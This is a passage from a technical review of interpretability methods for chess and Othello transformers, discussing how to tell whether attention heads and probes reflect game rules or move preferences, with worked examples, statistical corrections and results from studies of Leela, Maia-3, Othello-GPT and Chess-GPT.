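Leaving out the correlated predictors makes the estimate of β_P more precise, but the estimate no longer measures preference alone. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of every check and encodes no preference, and the chance of a move being a check rises by 0.1 for each unit of log policy. A regression without a term for checks will give a β_P of about 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which looks like a mild preference. Adding terms for checks, captures and attacks helps, but only with the tactical facts the researcher thought to include.

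The other weakness is that the regression doesn't show whether a head reads a preference or helps produce it. The policy comes out of the last layer, so it is downstream of every head. Suppose a head in layer 2 attends to undefended pieces, and later layers use its output to favour capturing them. The regression then shows attention rising with the policy because the head contributed to a preference that the network may not yet have formed at layer 2.

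Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to rank Leela's moves after each layer and compared each ranking with the final one, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only in the last few. So for a head in layer 5, the final policy is a poor guide to how moves ranked at that depth.

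A better predictor for such a head is the logit lens policy from just before its layer, because that policy can't include the head's own contribution. But the head and the earlier policy could both respond to the same tactical fact, so a positive coefficient would be suggestive at best. Regression is most useful for choosing which heads to test with matched positions.

### Changing the player's rating

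Maia-3 offers a contrast that needs no edited boards. One of its inputs is the rating of the player it should imitate, on the Elo scale that chess uses for playing strength. Monroe and colleagues turn a rating k into a vector by mixing two learned vectors, one for very weak play and one for engine-level play:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1 - \gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000 - k}{5000}$$

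Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 lowers γ from 0.86 to 0.50. The pieces, the legal moves and every weight in the network stay the same, but the policy can change a lot. A rule-like measurement should therefore stay constant across ratings. If a measurement changes, it can't be purely rule-like, although the change need not match the change in policy.

Work on the predecessor model supports the idea that only some of what a network represents depends on skill. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read chess concepts from the model's activations. Concepts that should depend on skill, such as the overall evaluation of the board, varied with the rating input, and the others did not. They also found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with the rating in only 27% of a random sample of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia, a set of separate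 networks for different ratings. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a good move becomes more likely at every step, and has to record the policy at each rating.

Litman's *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* used this input to investigate where Maia-3 computes a move. The 23-million-parameter version he tested has 8 layers of 16 heads. For each type of piece that can usefully fork (pawn, bishop, knight and rook), Litman took 500 positions from human games on Lichess in which one move attacks the enemy king and queen together. The move could not be a capture, and it had to land on an adequately defended square. He then removed each of the 128 heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the fork's logit changed, which took about 1.2 million runs per piece type.

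To summarise each set of 128 changes, Litman calculated a causal centre of mass, the average layer of the heads weighted by how much removing each one matters. For head h of layer m at rating k:

$$\mathrm{COM}(k) = \frac{\sum_{m,h} m\,|\Delta \ell_{m,h}(k)|}{\sum_{m,h} |\Delta \ell_{m,h}(k)|}$$

Suppose only two heads matter, one in layer 2 and one in layer 5, and removing either changes the logit by 0.6. The centre of mass is then layer 3.5. If the layer 5 head's effect grows to 1.8 and the layer 2 head's effect stays the same, the centre of mass moves to 4.25. The centre of mass can therefore move deeper even when no computation has moved out of the early layers.

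The centre of mass moved deeper at each of the 18 steps in rating, for every piece. The table covers positions where the fork was the model's first choice at all 19 ratings.

| Forking piece | Positions | Shift from 700 to 2500, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | +0.52 ± 0.04 |
| Bishop | 243 | +0.55 ± 0.04 |
| Knight | 368 | +0.88 ± 0.03 |
| Rook | 238 | +0.52 ± 0.04 |

Litman tested the shifts by shuffling the rating labels within each position 1,000 times. The observed shifts were larger than those produced by shuffling (p < 0.001 for each piece). More than half of the knight's shift occurs between ratings of 700 and 1100, and the last step, from 2400 to 2500, adds only 0.013 layers.

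Individual heads behave much like the two-head example. Removing L2H8 lowers a fork's logit by 0.5 to 0.75, whatever the piece or rating. The effects of L5H2 and L7H12 on knight forks grow by a factor of four to eight as the rating rises, and by a rating of 2500 the two heads account for 30% of the total effect. In a position from a game Maia-3 played against itself, L2H8 seems to attend to valuable pieces near each other on diagonals. L5H2 attends in a knight pattern, most strongly from a valuable piece to a square where a knight would fork it and another piece. L7H12 attends similarly but more diffusely.

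#### Is the deepening a preference?

Litman tested whether the computation deepens at higher ratings because the network becomes more confident in the fork. The test used moves that become less likely as the rating rises. In the same positions, the probability of the most likely alternative to the fork fell from 0.13–0.15 to 0.06–0.09, depending on the forking piece, yet the alternative's centre of mass deepened by 0.22 to 0.29 layers. Blunders, defined here as the most likely moves that leave a piece free to capture, deepened by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, although their probability fell by more than half for three of the pieces and by a third for bishops. Litman chose each comparison move once, at a rating of 1500, so it stayed the same throughout the sweep.

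A measurement that rises both for moves the network favors more and for moves it favors less isn't preference-like in the sense used here. Most of it seems to track the skill setting itself. The extra depth of knight forks, however, is large. Across all 500 positions, the knight fork deepened by 0.850 layers and the best other move by 0.337, an excess of 0.513. Among the 13 categories of Lichess puzzle that Litman tested, the largest excess was 0.300, for checkmates delivered by a knight against a boxed-in king. For sacrifices, the excess was indistinguishable from zero. Puzzles with longer solutions showed no clear pattern, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences.

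Litman also combined the sweep with edited positions. The centre of mass moved 0.86 layers deeper for a knight fork, 0.40 for a version that only gave check, and 0.34 for a version that only attacked the queen. He takes this as consistent with a fork being more than the sum of its parts. The comparison is shaky because the centre of mass is a ratio, so its shifts need not add up even if the underlying effects do.

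The individual heads are more informative than the average. We'd expect a steady effect like L2H8's from a head that supplies a fact about the board, such as where the valuable pieces are. L5H2 has a knight-shaped pattern, but its effect grows severalfold with rating while the rules stay fixed, so its contribution to the fork's logit can't reflect only the rules. This growth has at least two possible explanations. L5H2's output may be larger at higher ratings, or the output may stay the same while later layers use it more. Measuring the attention weights and the size of the head's output at every rating would distinguish the two, but Litman's attention maps show only a rating of 2400.

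Two features of the metric also limit how well it can measure preference. First, it uses absolute values, so a head that lowers a blunder's logit by 1 counts as much as a head that raises it by 1. The deepening for blunders could therefore come from later heads that suppress them. Second, it tracks one logit at a time, so a head that raised the logits of all moves equally would have a large causal mass. That head would have no effect on the policy, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. A signed measure of how much a head favours one legal move over another would be closer to preference.

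Litman also confirmed the deepening without ablation. Using the logit lens, he found that the fork reaches 75% of its final logit later in the network as the rating goes up. The work is a single author's preprint, and its full results cover one model size, though Litman says initial results suggest that the finding also holds in the models with 5 million and 79 million parameters.

### Who decides which moves are good?

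Labels for good and bad moves can come from the network's own policy or from an outside source such as a strong engine. The policy is the natural choice for questions about preference, because "preference" here means the network's policy. In *Fork around and find out part 3*, a "good" move is the model's first choice, and a "bad" move ranks 10th or lower and has a probability of at most 2%.

The drawback is a circularity. A move's logit is partly the work of the head under study, so choosing moves with high logits also selects cases where the head happened to push upward. Suppose the head's contribution a and everything else b vary independently across moves and follow normal distributions, and measure each from its average. Then:

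$$E[a \mid a + b = \ell] = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}\;\ell$$

If a head contributes 5% of the variance in move logits, it adds an average of 0.2 logits to moves that score 4 logits above average. A researcher who removes the head will therefore find that it "supports good moves", even if its output was random noise. This could easily explain small effects, but it can't explain effects of several logits from one head.

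Outside labels avoid the circularity, but they measure a move's quality rather than the network's preference. In some datasets the outside label always matches the network's own move, as in Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, all of which Leela solves. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, the two usefully differ, because the winning move is known and the network plays another.

These puzzles bear on head L12H12 in Leela, which often links the best move's target square to that of the same player's next move. Deleting that one attention entry still lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles (enough to take a probability of 50% down to 18%). So the head can support a winning line that the network doesn't end up playing, which counts against the idea that L12H12 merely follows the final choice. It doesn't rule out a link to preference, because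 63.4% of the puzzles were still solved after the last attention layer, and the network may have favoured the winning move when L12H12 ran.

Different outputs of the same network can favor different moves, so a claim about its "preference" needs to specify which output it means. Leela also has a value head, which estimates who will win. In 97.0% of those puzzles, the value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the policy chose.

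For Maia-3, the two kinds of label should disagree often, because human players frequently don't play an engine's first choice. On Tang and colleagues' test positions, Stockfish picked the human's move only about 40% of the time. Some disagreements will be between equally good moves, so a researcher would want positions where the engine rates one move clearly higher. Positions where a human-like network strongly favours a known mistake give a particularly clean test, since a head that tracks quality and one that tracks preference should then point to different moves.

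### Testing hundreds of heads at once

A search through all the heads will turn up some false positives by chance. If no head in Leela had any preference and a researcher tested all 360 at the usual 5% threshold, about 18 would still pass. In the 23-million-parameter Maia-3, about 6 of 128 would. Testing several contrasts on each head creates more chances for false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of tests, found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where some internal signals correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive.

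The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 360 heads, that means requiring p < 0.00014. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which:

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\, q$$

It then accepts the first r results, and q limits the expected share of false discoveries among them. With 360 heads and a q of 0.05, the tenth-smallest p-value must be below about 0.0014.

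Permutation tests need enough shuffles to reach such thresholds. Litman's 1,000 are plenty for four tests, one for each piece, but testing 128 heads separately with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 2,560. For a preference test, the natural shuffle swaps policy values among the legal moves of the same piece in the same position. This keeps geometry and legality intact and breaks only the link with the network's preference. Recording the largest result across all heads in each shuffle gives a threshold that accounts for the whole search.

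Litman's plots highlight the head with the most causal mass at the lowest rating and the head whose mass grows the most. Selecting heads this way also inflates their measured values. The largest growth among 128 heads, for example, will usually be somewhat exaggerated, because chance affects which head ranks first. Growth by a factor of four or more is unlikely to be luck alone, but an estimate from fresh positions would be more trustworthy.

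Sandmann and colleagues used separate puzzles for selection and testing in a different experiment, where they added a vector to Leela's activations to make it play less cautiously. They picked the best strength for the vector on a random half of the puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. Heads can be selected the same way, but positions from one game should stay in the same half, since they often share most of their pieces. New positions are also needed when the definitions change during the work. Litman, for instance, refined his criteria for forks after realising that they might be mishandling discovered checks.

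Some false discoveries survive every correction for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those the same analysis produces in a randomised network, and recommends using such networks as the baseline. This baseline is relevant to Leela because the piece-move geometry in its input might produce traces of piece movement in heads with random weights, before any training. Partly trained copies can serve as another baseline to show when in training a pattern appears.

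## What does a network trained on random legal games show?

Matched positions can separate a rule from a preference in a trained network. Another approach is to train a network on random legal games, which favour no legal move over another, and then look at what its heads do. Researchers have done this with Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

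Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of such games. It has 8 layers of 8 heads. Its only input is the list of moves so far, and it starts with no information about the board or the rules. Each token therefore stands for a move, whereas in Leela and Maia-3 it stands for a square. The attention pattern shows which earlier moves the network reads from.

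### A target without favourites

Li and colleagues trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves. If K moves are legal and each is equally likely to come next, the expected loss is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{m\ \text{legal}} \log p(m) \;\ge\; \log K$$

The loss reaches its minimum, log K, only when each of the K legal moves has a probability of 1/K. With ten legal moves, an even 10% each gives a loss of 2.30. A network that put 55% on one move and 5% on each of the others would have a loss of 2.76, so training lowers the probability of the favoured move. Putting probability on an illegal move also raises the loss.

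This assumes that each move in the games was chosen at random, with equal probability, from the legal moves. Li and colleagues describe sampling the endpoints of the game tree uniformly, which, taken literally, would favour moves that leave more continuations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), who studied the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, describe the moves as uniformly chosen, but neither procedure rewards winning.

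Networks trained on random legal games come very close to the ideal move probabilities. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) reports a score of 0.995 for one such network, on a scale where 0 means guessing evenly among all moves, legal or not, and 1 means matching the ideal probabilities. The policy barely varies among legal moves, so a preference-like measurement has almost no variation to track. The heads should therefore encode information about moves that helps determine which are legal, though possibly through shortcuts that don't match the written rules.

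### The championship version

Li and colleagues also trained a version on games from Othello championships, where players were trying to win. On held-out games, the random-game version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. Its error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02%.

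The championship version may have learned the rules less well because it had far fewer training games, rather than because learning strategy got in the way. It had only about 112,000, and the random-game version had almost 180 times as many. Evidence from chess suggests that the number of games matters a lot. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained networks on half a million random games and on half a million high-quality ones. Between 94.65% and 96.71% of these networks' moves were legal, whichever kind of game they had learned from. With 8 to 16 million games, the share rose to at least 99.75%, again for both kinds.

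Other differences come from the training target. Balogh and Jelasity point out that predicting the next move in good games doesn't let a network distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, since players avoid both. A low probability from the championship version could therefore mean that a move is illegal or just bad, an ambiguity the random-game version doesn't have.

Li and colleagues also changed each network's internal representation of one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, those squares usually mattered too, but so did many others, which fits the idea that expert moves depend on the wider position.

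This is good evidence that the two versions use the board differently, but the published maps cover only a few positions. The maps also depend on probes that misclassify at least 9.4% of squares in the championship version, compared with 1.7% at the best layer of the random-game version. Some of the extra squares could therefore be noise from the less accurate probe.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compares the same two networks by replacing some of their proposed moves with other legal moves. The network trained on random games then produces nearly perfect games, while the one trained on championship games fails immediately. The difference in training data may also explain this result.

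### What the heads gather

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network of the same size on random games and sorted its heads by attention pattern. "Mine" heads read from earlier moves by the player whose turn it is, and "theirs" heads read from the opponent's. Since the players usually alternate, these patterns are striped, with attention on every other move. "First" heads read from the opening move, and "last" heads read from one of the two most recent moves.

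| Layer | Mine | Theirs | First | Last | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 | 62% | 25% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| 6 | 50% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 7 | 10% | 12% | 29% | 0% | 49% |
| 8 | 0% | 26% | 26% | 23% | 24% |

None of the named head types follows a row, column or diagonal, although the legality of an Othello move depends on these lines. The heads seem to track who played where. The network needs this information to apply the rule for legal moves, but the information is neither the rule itself nor a preference.

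Dividing the moves by player makes sense because the rule is the same for both colours. The player to move needs a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own discs at the far end. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents the board relative to the player to move. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of activations, identified squares as black, white or empty with about 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty".

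The attention heads in the first layer supply much of the information about which squares are empty. Nanda and colleagues found that the output of these heads for a played move points nearly opposite to the direction that represents its square as empty, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention and 98.9% just after it.

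Later moves can change a disc's colour, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to tell its current colour. Hazineh and colleagues' probe classified 90.8% of squares correctly after the first layer and 99.5% by layer 6, so the layers in between must correct for discs that have flipped. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, which could help with these corrections.

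The network might not use the board that can be read from its state, so Nanda and colleagues tested this by editing that board. For example, they added the "mine" direction to the network's state to turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

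### Where the network works out legality

By the middle layers, the state of the latest move encodes the whole board in a vector of 512 numbers. Checking a diagonal no longer requires moving information between tokens, so the feed-forward part of a layer can do it alone. Each neuron in that part responds to its own weighted combination of the numbers in the state.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that follow the rules of the game. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation from the board. Each tree was at most four questions deep, and the questions covered what was on a square, where the last move was and which discs it had flipped. For example, one neuron might respond when a square is empty, the next square along a diagonal holds an opponent's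 disc and the one after that holds the mover's own, which is enough to make a move to the empty square legal.

In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-explained neurons with their trees' predictions left the network's legal-move accuracy high, but removing those neurons reduced accuracy sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

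Singh and colleagues then tested individual patterns. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the neurons matching one line and measured the effect in positions where only that line made the move legal. As a control, they switched off the same neurons in positions where only the other line did. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block:

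| Effect on the move's probability | Matching line | Control line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 | 2.0 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% | 4.4 |
| Falls below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| Falls below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% | 10.1 |

Singh and colleagues summarise the damage as about 5 to 10 times greater on matching patterns, but that ratio compares the chances of a very large drop. The average drop is only twice as great. With the central squares included, the ratios for large drops are between three and four. Even after the ablation, the network nearly always ranked legal moves above illegal ones. The neurons contribute to the rule they appear to encode, but other parts of the network must contribute too.

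The network also seems to use shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes identifies all the legal moves at a layer before the full board becomes readable. Late in the game, a move to an empty square is more likely to be legal, so a rougher test may be enough. Similarly, a chess head that matches a rule imperfectly may be approximating the rule, with no preference involved.

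A network can therefore encode a rule largely outside its attention layers. Removing a "mine" head would probably make Othello-GPT predict more illegal moves, but only because the neurons that check legality would lose some of their input. Likewise, the feed-forward layers of a chess network might detect pins even if no attention head responds to them.

The comparison with chess is limited because some of the contrast between piece-shaped heads in chess and striped heads in Othello may come from a difference in format. Leela and Maia-3 keep a separate state for each square, so attention has to bring together information about a diagonal before the network can check that diagonal.

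### Changing the board and the skill in Chess-GPT

A network trained on human games has to learn both the rules and what people tend to play. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two such networks, known as Chess-GPT, to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written as text. The 8-layer version plays legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer version 99.8%. Unlike Maia-3, which receives a rating as an input, Chess-GPT has to infer the players' strength from their moves.

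Linear probes recovered both kinds of information from the 16-layer version. They identified the contents of squares with 99.6% accuracy. They also distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

To edit the board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction representing that piece on its square, without changing the text of the game. Across 5,000 positions, the share of the network's next moves that were legal on a board without the piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0% in the 16-layer version and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the 8-layer one. The edit also blurred the network's representation of some other pieces, which may account for part of the remaining error.

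To change how skillfully the network played, he averaged its activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, then took the difference between the two averages. He added or subtracted this vector while the network played Stockfish at its lowest level, roughly 1300 Elo. A draw counts as half a win.

| Network and starting position | Unedited win rate | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
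|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Over 98% of moves stayed legal under these edits, so the quality of play can change a great deal while the network mostly follows the rules. But Karvonen chose edits that met this 98% threshold, and larger ones produced illegal moves and random characters. The threshold also allows the 16-layer version's rate of illegal moves to rise from 0.2% to nearly 2%. The experiment shows that skill can be separated from rule-following over a useful range, but not that the two are independent.

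The skill probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill. The large gains after random moves therefore probably occurred because the network had been imitating weak players until the edit corrected its estimate of the players' skill. A researcher who tests a network trained on human games on random positions could change its preferences as well as the board.

Karvonen's edits act on the residual stream, so they don't identify which heads carry board or skill information. The skill probe was most accurate at the final layer, while the board probe peaked earlier, at layer 12 of 16 in the larger network. He suggests that the network first computes the board state and a range of possible moves, and that its estimate of skill then influences which move it selects.

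### Comparing heads across the two kinds of training

No published study appears to match heads between a network trained on random games and one trained on expert games. The closest work on attention is *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024). It took networks trained on games played to win and tested them on sequences of random legal moves. It used the last layer's attention to infer which earlier moves had led to later ones. The networks were more likely to play a legal move when this structure was clear. This links attention to legality, but the study had no network trained on random games for comparison.

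Balogh and Jelasity have built much of what a matched comparison would need. Their 24 chess networks all have the same architecture, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and were trained on six sets of random and curated games. Some learn to predict the next move in human games. Others train on the same games, but their target gives equal probability to each piece that can move, then divides each piece's share equally among the squares it can reach. Comparing these two groups would keep the positions fixed and change only whether the target contains a preference. The networks are public, but Balogh and Jelasity compared only how they play and what probes find in them, so the comparison of attention heads remains to be done.

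Heads would need matching by what they do, since head 3 in one network has no particular connection to head 3 in another. A researcher could run both networks on the same positions and pair the heads whose attention patterns are most alike. Even two networks trained on the same games will differ if they start from different random weights, so the comparison needs several copies of each. Let s be the average similarity of paired heads, with R for random-game networks and E for expert-game ones:

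$$\Delta = \frac{s_{RR} + s_{EE}}{2} - s_{RE}$$

If Δ is near zero, the type of game changes the heads no more than a new random start does.

The heads' outputs are harder to compare, because two networks can store the same information in different directions. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled move names. The directions representing the two boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after they rotated one set to fit the other. But the same procedure gave 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions, so a high score after rotation can be misleading. Measuring each head's effect on the logits of legal moves avoids this problem.

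The test positions should include both random and expert games, because a network can fail on unfamiliar positions. Balogh and Jelasity tested their networks against an opponent that chooses legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. After 60 random opening moves, a network trained on 16 million Lichess games made an illegal move in 86% of games, 48 percentage points more than after openings from its training data. Training on random games does not guarantee legal play either, as a network trained on 10 million of them made an illegal move in 97% of games, even after familiar openings.

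If knight-shaped heads appeared equally in networks trained on random legal games and networks trained on expert games, learning the rules would be enough to explain their shape. If they appeared only after expert training, they might encode a preference, or tactical facts that don't help predict random moves.

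## What can a probe settle?

An attention pattern shows where a head reads, while a probe can test what information the head writes. Training a probe leaves the network's weights unchanged, so high accuracy means that a fact such as "the knight on d4 can legally move to e6" can be read from the activations. But the network may not have computed this fact and may never use it.

### Linear and bilinear probes

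A linear probe takes the state h_i of one square and gives each possible answer a weighted sum as its score:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_i + b)$$

This suits facts about one square, such as whether the piece there is pinned. A move involves two squares, and adding a score for d4 to a score for e6 can't express that they are a knight's move apart. A bilinear probe multiplies the two states instead:

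$$s_{ij} = h_i^\top B\, h_j + c, \qquad B = U^\top V$$

Each entry of B weights the product of one number from the state of square i and one from the state of square j. The states in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied have 768 numbers each, so a full B has 589,824 entries. Giving U and V 32 rows each reduces this to 49,152 weights. The formula has the same form as the query-key part of an attention score, so a bilinear probe is much like an extra attention head that a researcher trains to answer one question.

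The probe can read either the residual stream or the output of a single head. The residual stream at d4 contains the input plus everything that earlier layers have added, so success there doesn't identify the component responsible. To test one head, the researcher trains the probe on that head's output, o_i. In Leela this output has only 32 independent numbers, so the probe has less information to use. The head might also copy information that d4 already had, which the researcher can check by running the same probe on the residual stream just before the head.

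### When the probe does the work

In most positions, fewer than 50 of the 4,096 pairs of squares form a legal move, so a legality probe that always predicts "illegal" is right about 99% of the time. Balancing the legal and illegal examples fixes this. A harder problem is that legality follows from the board position, so the probe may compute it from information about the board rather than find it already computed in the network.

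Here is a constructed example in which each square's state contains only its address and the piece on it. Let T_ij be 1 if the squares are a knight's move apart, N_i be 1 if the mover has a knight on i, and F_j be 1 if the mover has any piece on j. Otherwise each is 0. A bilinear probe with a full B can learn this score:

$$s_{ij} = T_{ij} + N_i - F_j - 1.5$$

The probe's score is positive for pseudo-legal knight moves and negative for everything else. From d4 to e6 it is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and from d4 to c2, where White has a piece, it is −0.5. The probe classifies every move correctly even though no network has computed anything. Pins are a better target, because the pin on the d-file depends on the king on d1 and the rook on d8. A probe that reads only d4 and e6 can't detect the pin unless the network has brought information about the king and rook to one of those squares.

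A probe for the best move has a similar weakness. Suppose the network's first choice is a capture in 60% of positions and each position has three legal captures. A probe that picks one of the captures at random has no information about which one the network ranks first, yet it is right 20% of the time, about 800 times as often as a random pair of squares would be.

### Untrained networks and arbitrary labels

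One way to check whether a probe computes legality itself is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The random layers still pass the board along in scrambled form, so a probe that computes legality should do fairly well on both networks. But the scrambling may make the board harder to read, and part of any accuracy gap would then reflect how well the trained network preserves its input. Training a probe directly on the input gives a second baseline without that problem.

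Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that uses arbitrary labels. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

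They did the same for a task in which the probe finds the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control task, the probe had to link each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, with the choice made at random for each vocabulary item.

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
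| Parts of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Word pairs | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Word pairs | Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4% | 73.7% | 16.7 |
| Word pairs | One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, helped the bilinear probe but not most of the probes with hidden layers. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Anyone who uses probe accuracy to find the layer where a chess network represents legality could have the same problem.

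Control tasks detect a probe that memorises, but not one that computes a rule. A chess version could give an arbitrary label to each of the roughly 680,000 combinations of two squares and the pieces on them. The probe in the constructed example has 77 numbers per square (64 for the address and 13 for the contents), and so 5,929 weights in B. With so few weights, it would do little better than chance on the arbitrary labels, but it would be perfect on pseudo-legal knight moves. Its selectivity would be high even though the example contains no network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference is too strong when the property is a rule of a game.

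Language researchers have raised other objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its control label never changes, so the control task rewards pure memorising in a way that real language doesn't. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.48% on a control task and so looked the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the network's states. By this measure, a probe that needs a lot of training data or a complicated formula scores worse, even if it is just as accurate.

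### Which of the legal moves?

None of these checks separates a rule from a preference, because a network can represent legality very well and have no favourite among the legal moves. The remedy is to give the probe the legal set and score it only on choosing within that set. If L_i is the set of squares to which the piece on i can legally move, the probe's prediction becomes:

$$q(j) = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in L_i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

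A probe that has found only legality gives all these moves the same score, so each gets a probability of 1/|L_i|.

Suppose the knight on d4 has a 70% probability of moving to e6, 5% of moving to c6, and 5% in total for its other four legal moves. The remaining 20% goes to other pieces. If the knight moves, the probability that it goes to e6 is 70/80, or 87.5%. The table shows how much probability a probe could put on e6 if it spread its guess evenly over the squares that each kind of information leaves open.

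| Information the probe finds | Squares left | Probability on e6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 1.6% |
| Knight movement on an empty board | 8 | 12.5% |
| Legality | 6 | 16.7% |
| Legality, and which squares a pawn attacks | 4 | 25% |
| The same, and which squares attack the rook | 2 | 50% |
| The network's policy | n/a | 87.5% |

Compared with a guess among all 64 squares, a probe that finds only legality looks about ten times better than chance. Compared with a guess among the six legal moves, it is exactly at chance. But a probe can also beat one in six by finding tactical facts, so the baseline should include those too. Write q_0 for the baseline's prediction and j* for the move the network favours. The average gain in bits over n positions is:

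$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum \log_2 \frac{q(j^*)}{q_0(j^*)}$$

If the probe puts 80% on e6, it gains 2.26 bits over a baseline that includes only legality, but only 0.68 bits over one that also includes the tactical facts. About 70% of what looked like preference was therefore information about pawns and the rook. In practice, q_0 can come from the same kind of probe trained on the raw board and a list of such facts. As with matched positions, the test also needs cases where the network prefers c6.

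*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a related control on language models. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state comes. The control shuffles labels among states at the same point in the reasoning, which preserves that cue but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 of the main probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and 0.5 is guessing. The chess equivalent is to shuffle policy values among one piece's legal moves.

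### Reading Leela's next move

Jenner and colleagues trained a bilinear probe to predict a move that Leela has not yet reached. The target is the third move of the principal variation, which follows the player's first move and the opponent's reply. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The probe should find h4 and then d4 from the network's states in the puzzle's starting position.

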